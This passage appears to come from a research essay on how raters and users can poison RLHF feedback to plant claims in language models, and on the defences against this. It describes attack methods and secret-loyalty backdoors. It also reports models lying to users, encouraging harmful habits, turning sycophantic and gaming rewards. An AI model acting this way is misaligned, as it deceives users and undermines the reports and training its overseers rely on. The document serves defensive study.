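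This division would have frustrated a contractor who asked for real wags and ranked them first. The reward model might have learned to score such answers highly, but the contractor's request would not have been used in reinforcement learning. During that stage, the reward model scored only InstructGPT's replies to customers' prompts, and a plain question about wags would almost never produce a real one. The contractor would have done better to write an example answer, since OpenAI used those for supervised training. Customers could supply prompts for reinforcement learning but could not determine the rewards, which depended on the contractors' preferences.

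*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that at one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data for Anthropic's early assistant by writing and rating conversations. If that share held for the 86,000 comparisons in the first dataset, these workers made an average of about 3,400 choices each, or 17 times the 200 hostile records in the main vote-only experiment.

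Anthropic assessed these workers on their writing rather than on which replies they preferred, and later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. With so much ordinary disagreement, a worker who consistently favoured one claim would have been hard to spot. The workers also unintentionally rewarded some falsehoods. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

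Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) also wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers, which came from different versions of the model. For Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators could also edit the chosen answer or give the model feedback to revise it. Meta ranked the improved answer above the two originals. All three answers needed a common prompt, so the training prompt presumably left out the annotator's feedback. If so, annotators could use instructions to shape an answer and have the model learn it as a reply to the original question alone, the pairing of prompt and answer that gives a rater the most control.

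More recent projects differ in how much control they give annotators. Annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, held live conversations of 4 to 10 turns, picked the replies to continue from, and could write an answer themselves when the models' answers were poor. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, took its prompts from existing collections of chatbot conversations. It had three to five people independently compare each pair of answers, then averaged the three scores that agreed most. An annotator with an agenda could not choose the prompt or be sure that their score would be counted.

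### Experts who write the scoring rules

Some companies now pay experts to write scoring rules instead of comparing answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using checklists as the reward in on-policy training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Surge AI does this. An expert writes a prompt, a reference answer and 10 to 40 criteria, and a second expert reviews them. During training, another model checks each sampled answer against the criteria, and an answer that meets more of them gets a higher reward.

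Criteria let an expert convey far more than a single vote. They apply to every answer the model samples for that prompt, and the partial credit helps with rare outputs. The experts also adjust the difficulty so that models succeed some of the time, in line with the $p(1-p)$ rule. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these prompts raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points. The model also improved on two outside tests.

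Mehta and colleagues advise experts to include the correct answer in any factual criterion, so that the judging model doesn't have to rely on memory. An expert who wanted real wags could write a criterion in the same way, requiring the answer to describe an African jungle animal. The judging model would probably enforce it, so the main safeguard would be the second expert.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

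In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated training on chatbot users' votes. Language models played the users, who asked for personal support, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, or opinions on politics. After each round, the researchers used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

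Within a few rounds, the model told users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraged harmful habits, because these answers earned better ratings. In one test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while treating everyone else normally. Its prompt included notes on each user's history and character, so it could tell the two groups apart. Good feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this because their prompts contained different notes.

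These simulated users' messages partly served as instructions, even though the users weren't trying to write the model's outputs. Someone who asks whether to start smoking again, and plainly hopes for a yes, has already given the model the view it needs to repeat. Later users wrote the same kinds of messages, so the behaviour didn't have to transfer from a special request to a plain question, unlike in the vote-only experiment. The behaviour also became more extreme over repeated rounds, which the vote-only experiment didn't test.

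In the 2025 version of the study, Williams and colleagues report that adding safety examples as a precaution had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations often helped. But in the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies and led the model to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests mostly showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity. The study can't be used to estimate how many real people would reward such answers, because the researchers wrote the prompts that determined how the simulated users voted.

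### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Votes from real users seem to have contributed to a related problem in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the votes had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy,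 because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the votes caused.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for several reasons. Its automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so this check relied partly on the same signal that was skewing the training.

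OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. It did not say in either account that it would stop training on votes.

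The episode suggests that votes can help shift the behaviour of a product with 500 million weekly users even when nobody intends to insert anything into it. However, the votes encouraged a general tendency to agree rather than a particular claim. Agreement is already common in answers to ordinary prompts, and many users reward it independently. A lone user promoting the claim that wags are real would have neither advantage.

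### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published measurements from a deliberate attempt to train on users' reactions. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million answers from the Meta AI chatbot, 100,000 of which users had marked with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

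In a live trial, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than a version trained without them. Its tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes repeated it on every turn. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one.

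Sparse feedback gives persistent voters a lot of influence. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so someone who left one on every answer would be giving hearts at about a thousand times the usual rate. Han and colleagues also kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to counter them.

Promoting one false claim this way would still be difficult. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it might learn little about wags from 200 hearts among 100,000. Even if it learned to favour answers that treat wags as real, it could reward such an answer only when the chatbot produced one among the four it sampled for a prompt.

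### Coding assistants

In a code editor, much of the prompt is the user's own code. The company Cursor trains Tab, which suggests the next edit, on whether users accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $a$, showing a suggestion earns an average of

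$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance exceeds 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described similar training for Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Users' edits, complaints and other reactions affect the reward, but Cursor decides how to count them. Cursor can release an updated model every five hours.

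Small details of that process had large effects. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, which are failed attempts to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

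A hostile user may have more success with coding assistants than with chatbots, since insecure code transferred better than false claims in the vote-only experiment. Frequent updates would also let the user respond to the effects of earlier votes. At Composer's fastest pace, more than 30 rounds would be possible in a week. But Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Composer needs large batches because its reward is noisy. Two hundred votes would have far less influence on such an update than they had in the experiment's batches of 33 records.

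### Training services run by customers

Some companies sell reinforcement learning as a service, in which the customer supplies the tasks and the reward function, and the provider runs and updates the model. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that hostile rewards have removed a model's safety behaviour on a commercial service.

Customers may not need to rely on prompts and rewards. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, they also supply the training data and write the loss function and the training loop. Sampling from the model is optional, so a customer who wants real wags can write a paragraph about them and train the model on it directly. The on-policy restriction is not a safeguard if customers can ignore it. But a customer changes only their own version of the model, whereas votes on a chatbot can affect everyone who uses it.

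### Who controls what

The table shows how control is divided in these systems.

| System | Prompt | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, rankings | Contractors and customers | Model | Contractors |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | Customers | Model | Reward model trained on the contractors' rankings |
| Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 | Paid rater | Model | The same rater |
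| Llama 3 | Paid rater | Model, with edits or feedback from the rater | The same rater |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Earlier chatbot users | Two models | Three to five annotators |
| Surge AI's criteria | Expert | Model | Another model applying the expert's criteria |
| ChatGPT and Meta AI | User | Model | User votes, combined with the company's other rewards |
| Cursor | User, partly through code | Model | Cursor's formula, based on the user's reactions |
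| Tinker | Customer | Model or customer | Customer |

Outsiders have the most difficulty finding out whether a developer keeps a rater's instructions in the training prompt and which records it discards. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers mostly explained how annotators compared answers but gave few details about prompt selection or data filtering. Lambert notes that some applications use collected preferences to train future models, while others use them only to compare existing ones.

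No one has been publicly confirmed to have deliberately trained a claim into a deployed model through prompts and votes, but such a case would be hard to detect. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because it affected ordinary conversations. A false claim about an obscure animal would appear only when someone asked about that animal, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it came from votes, a web page or a hallucination. A provider could search its records for users who repeatedly request a claim and then upvote it. Some providers may already do this and discard the votes, which would also leave no public trace.

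## Oversight designs that rely on raters not writing outputs

Developers often treat ratings from strangers as safer than text from strangers, but the arguments for this are weaker when the rater also writes the prompt. They argue that users can't insert content, that honest votes outnumber hostile ones, that an insider who only scores outputs can do little harm, and that the model refuses to write the worst material. All four arguments depend on the on-policy restriction.

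### The arguments for trusting raters

The usual argument for user feedback, as Hillel and colleagues describe it, assumes that users can't dictate responses and that habits learned in contrived contexts won't spread to ordinary ones. The first assumption is false, since a user can ask the model to repeat a paragraph, and the second is only partly true. When the instruction stayed in the training prompt, dictated claims about wags rarely appeared in open-ended answers, but an insecure coding habit appeared in most of them.

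The dilution argument depends on honest votes counteracting hostile ones, but a rater who writes the prompt can choose a topic on which nobody else votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback is then "largely orthogonal" to the hostile votes. In the one-step formula, this means the inner product between the two kinds of update is close to zero, so ordinary votes do little to cancel hostile ones. In their tests, adding 100 hostile records to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose false financial news from 34% to 73%. Dilution should work better on questions that many people ask and rate, but no published experiment appears to measure this.

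Dilution can fail even when raters don't write prompts. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed raters who each receive a fixed set of examples and can only choose between two outputs. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The rater exaggerates a preference about a feature of the outputs that nobody cares about, so no other ratings counteract it. An obscure invented animal could give a rater a similar opportunity, although the proof uses a simplified model of preferences.

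According to *AI Integrity*, poisoning post-training data mostly requires someone inside the company, because that data is private. It recommends controls such as requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset. Those controls wouldn't stop a rater, who submits records through the approved channel. *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists compromised human feedback among the ways to make a model secretly serve someone's interests. An insider who only scores answers to other people's prompts is limited to the answers those prompts produce. Writing the prompts as well removes that limit, but the insider still has to do a lot of work.

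More complex behaviours take more examples to train. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen2.5 models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of a suitable kind. A simple trigger with a fixed response took fewer than 1,000 examples to work nearly every time. The loyalty took tens of thousands and appeared in about 70% of new conversations with such users. Training also needed counterexamples in which the model refused. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations where the user's views didn't qualify. With them, the rate was 1.5%. Lamerton and Roger used supervised training on text from other models, whereas a rater would have to get the model itself to write every example.

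Refusals screen out only content that looks harmful. A model is unlikely to refuse to write a paragraph about wags or a script with one insecure setting. Rewards can also make a model refuse less often. For as little as $20, Huang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on a commercial service, using harmful requests and a reward for harmful answers. The model's average harmfulness score rose from 5.3 to 53.0 on requests from the same collection, and from 0.2 to 67.7 on a separate benchmark. The starting score of 5.3 suggests that the model already gave a few harmful answers, which the rewards could reinforce. A rater still has no harmful answer to reward if the model refuses the request every time, however the rater words it.

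### What the restriction still provides

Even by writing prompts, a rater can't reward anything that the model is unable or unwilling to write. This dependence on what the model writes can also limit overseers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that training can fail when a model avoids sampling the behaviour that developers want to strengthen.

The restriction also means that a rater who wants a particular answer has to ask for it, which leaves the request next to the answer in the conversation log, usually under the rater's account. If an annotator writes the answer instead, the record may contain only the finished text. One odd request means little, but a developer who keeps the logs and checks them would easily find 200 requests to choose between the same two statements about wags.

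Filters can also be more effective here than in pretraining, because each record takes a separate conversation. In *AI Integrity*'s pretraining example, 287,000 planted tokens are enough to create a trigger. If a filter removes 99.9% of planted text, the attacker has to publish 287 million tokens, which is still less than 0.0003% of a hypothetical training set of 100 trillion, and software could generate that much easily. A chatbot user who needs to get 200 records past an equally good filter would have to hold 200,000 conversations. This assumes that records get through at random, however, and a user who finds a wording that always passes needs only 200 conversations.

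### Why deleting the instruction can backfire

A developer who deletes a strange instruction from a user's prompt but keeps the rest of the record can increase the user's control. In the more effective version of the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the prompt ends with the ordinary question, so deleting the instruction would leave that question, the false answer and an upvote. Such records changed the model far more than records that kept the instruction, as expected if a model learns little from words it was told to copy.

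Deleting the instruction also removes the evidence that a rater asked for the text. A later reviewer would see a plain question and a confident answer. A developer who distrusts an instruction would do better to discard the whole record or leave the instruction in place.

### Separating prompt writers from scorers

A developer could have someone other than the prompt's writer score the outputs, for example by assigning prompts to scorers at random. If 1,000 raters share the scoring equally, someone who plants 200 prompts can expect to score fewer than one of them (0.2 on average). A group of 50 colluding raters would score about 5% of the group's prompts.

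The separation is weaker than these figures suggest, because an honest scorer may reward the planted content. If the prompt writer requests an encyclopedia entry that treats the wag as a real animal, a well-written entry deserves a high score for following instructions. If the developer removes the instruction before the update, the prompt writer hardly needs the score, as the context distillation and honest-code experiments showed.

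The raters in the analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues have no control over their examples, but a dishonest rater can still skew the result. Random assignment would at least stop that rater from introducing wags.

Both measures appear untested against raters who plant prompts. They would also be awkward in a live product, because the person who asked a question often knows best whether the answer helped. A stranger would have to read the whole conversation to judge the answer, which raises privacy problems.

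### Flagging text that comes from the prompt

A developer could discard records in which the output mostly repeats the prompt. A more general filter would compare the output's probability with and without the rater's instruction. For the 30-token sentence about wags, the instruction accounted for 119 bits. The comparison would take roughly one more pass through the model for each record, plus a way to identify the instruction within the prompt.

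A search for repeated text would miss many personas, because a description of a naturalist needn't contain any words from the naturalist's answer. The probability comparison might catch them, but it would also flag honest work, because translations, summaries, edited drafts and stories in a requested style are improbable without the instructions behind them. If 100 records in a million are hostile, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would discard 99 hostile records and about 10,000 honest ones. *AI Integrity* also warns about filters that perform well in small tests but remove too much good data at scale.

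Some planted content might contain nothing for a filter to flag. *AI Integrity* describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose training examples got past a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. The paper also warns that subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs, as it does in on-policy training. A rater might therefore ask the model to adopt a trait, have it write about something unrelated and upvote the result. This might teach the model very little if the instruction stayed in the training prompt. Neither this voting attack nor the use of prompt-copying filters against hostile raters appears to have been tested.

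### Limiting the influence of each account

The simplest limit is a cap on how many votes from one account count towards training. With a cap of ten, 200 hostile votes would take 20 accounts. AATMF, an online guide to attacks on AI systems, suggests grouping votes by account age, device and timing to find coordinated accounts. It also recommends mixing in comparisons whose correct answers are already known and giving more weight to votes from trusted accounts, but offers no test results for these measures. A patient user could pass the known-answer checks by voting honestly on everything except wags.

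Caps work poorly for small teams of paid annotators. About 20 workers produced most of the data at one stage of developing Anthropic's early assistant, so a strict cap would have meant discarding much of that data or hiring many more people.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a statistical limit. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and combines them with a median. If nine raters place no value on calling wags real and a tenth gives it a value of 100, the average is 10 but the median is 0. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. Under strong assumptions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to

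$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe an output, $n$ is the number of examples each rater scores, and $\kappa$ is larger when those examples cover the possible outputs poorly. Coverage would be a problem for wags, since few raters would ever see an example about them.

Without extra assumptions, any method that always makes honesty a rater's best strategy can also do $k$ times worse than the best policy for the group, where $k$ is the number of raters. The proof uses a theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

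*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) modifies DPO to tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences. This addresses hostile votes on existing pairs of outputs, but a rater who writes the prompt can fill both sides of a pair, for example with two false claims about wags, so that neither label is right. *SAFER* (2025) reviews work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant harmful triggers through DPO, and notes that most studies demonstrated such weaknesses without systematically exploring how to detect or correct them.

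### Keeping prompts in a tamper-proof record

A developer could also record every prompt that contributes to training. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organization Forethought calls a rough note, proposes broader measures to stop attackers from making AI systems secretly loyal to them. In its preferred plan, companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit the trained model, and prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another. A weaker plan omits the record, and the weakest consists only of audits. According to the note, frontier companies are probably at the weakest level now.

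A useful record of feedback training would include the sampling prompt, the training prompt, the output, the score and the rater's account. *AI Integrity* recommends logging every transformation of the data, which would show when a developer's software had deleted an instruction. Forethought also suggests extra checks on data that companies generate partway through training, which includes all on-policy outputs.

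Filters and auditors could search the record, though it wouldn't stop an attack by itself. Lamerton and Roger tried this kind of search on their own training data by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. The ratings helped identify planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though with lower precision than at higher concentrations. The planted conversations encouraged extreme and harmful acts, so they probably stood out more than a paragraph about wags would. Hostile votes could also be much rarer. If 200 records in a million are hostile, a random sample of 100 has only a 2% chance of containing one, so the search would have to cover the whole log.

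*AI Integrity* acknowledges that many such security measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. Keeping users' prompts for long periods also creates a privacy risk. Tracking appears to be untested against raters who write prompts, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still lists measuring how well existing defences work as a future task.

### Testing bare prompts before release

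A developer can easily check whether someone has planted a claim about wags, but is unlikely to do so without already suspecting it. If 16% of answers to "What is a wag?" contain the claim, 20 samples will include it at least once 97% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger measured how much this knowledge matters. They tried five techniques for getting a model to reveal its loyalty, including asking directly and writing the start of its answer. None worked when the tester didn't know which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When the tester did know the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. On models trained with more diluted data, no technique succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts.

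At least for narrow loyalties, these results count against Forethought's January 2026 suggestion that black-box audits, which examine only a model's answers, "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in current models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly reports that people can already train loyalties that evade such audits into models with public weights.

A developer could use a log of raters' prompts to check whether an update changed the model's answers. The developer would take the questions from the logged prompts, remove the raters' instructions, and ask the model the same questions before and after the update. Some tests would also need wording similar to the raters' instructions, because a trait can disappear when the model is given only the question and return when the prompt resembles those instructions. This suggestion is untested, and it would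 be expensive if the log covered millions of topics.

### Probing a customer's reward function

A company that sells training can check a customer's reward function by giving it answers known to be bad. Huang and colleagues developed such a defence, called Bait.

The provider first trains a separate model to write harmful answers. During the customer's training run, it replaces some of the sampled answers in a group, by default 6 out of 24, with answers from the harmful model. The customer's reward function scores the whole group without knowing which answers the provider planted. The provider then calculates

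$$\delta = \bar r_{\text{planted}} - \bar r_{\text{model}}$$

which is the average reward for the planted answers minus the average for the model's own. If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the provider reverses the sign of the rewards, so training discourages the answers that the customer wanted to encourage. The planted answers never enter the update.

Huang and colleagues tested Bait on training runs that mixed harmful requests with a legitimate task. The table shows the model's harmfulness score after training and its accuracy on the legitimate task.

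| Legitimate task | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait | Accuracy without Bait | Accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints, a number game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld, simulated household tasks | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

In the EZPoints test, the model's harmfulness score was about 6.8 before training, so Bait prevented almost all of the increase. Results for the other two tasks varied considerably between runs.

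Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful reward function had scored. Early in training it also wrongly flagged up to 75% of legitimate groups, but this did little damage because the model was failing nearly every attempt at the legitimate task. Most of these groups therefore had only zero rewards, and reversing those rewards changed nothing.

A customer who knows about Bait can give the highest-scoring answers a reward of zero, assuming the provider planted them. This raised the share of missed groups to about 31%, but it didn't make the trained model significantly more harmful. The customer also ended up giving zero to harmful answers the model itself had written, which weakened the attack. The defence was less reliable when the provider planted only one answer per group. Huang and colleagues left other ways of evading Bait for future work. They tested Bait on models with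 up to 8 billion parameters on their own system, where it added 3.8% to training time and 46.7% to GPU memory use.

Bait detects only the kinds of bad answers the provider has anticipated. A function that rewards the sentence "wags are real" would give no reward to the provider's harmful answers. Once some of the model's own answers contained the sentence, $\delta$ would be negative and training would proceed as the customer wanted. To catch this, the provider would have to plant answers about wags.

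### What strict filters would discard

Most people who ask a model to play a role and then reward the result do nothing wrong. A novelist who asks for a naturalist's notes on an invented animal and upvotes the best version creates much the same record as someone who wants later users to believe the animal is real. Discarding all such records would remove examples that teach models to follow instructions, stay in character and write in a requested style.

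Developers also use added instructions to train behaviour on purpose, as in context distillation. In work published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers used them to build a model with a hidden objective for auditing research. They sampled several answers to each ordinary prompt under different added instructions, then used DPO to train the model on pairs of high- and low-reward answers.

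Text added to training prompts can reduce the harm from bad feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether users had solved simple addition problems correctly. The reward was sometimes higher for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting it, and a label in each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In testing, the label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a level the model had never seen in training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

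In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for an unbiased answer, the trained model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

The benefit disappeared in both experiments when the labels no longer matched the feedback or articles. A filter that removed all added text from the training prompts would also have removed the labels, and the resulting model would have accepted nearly half of the wrong sums.
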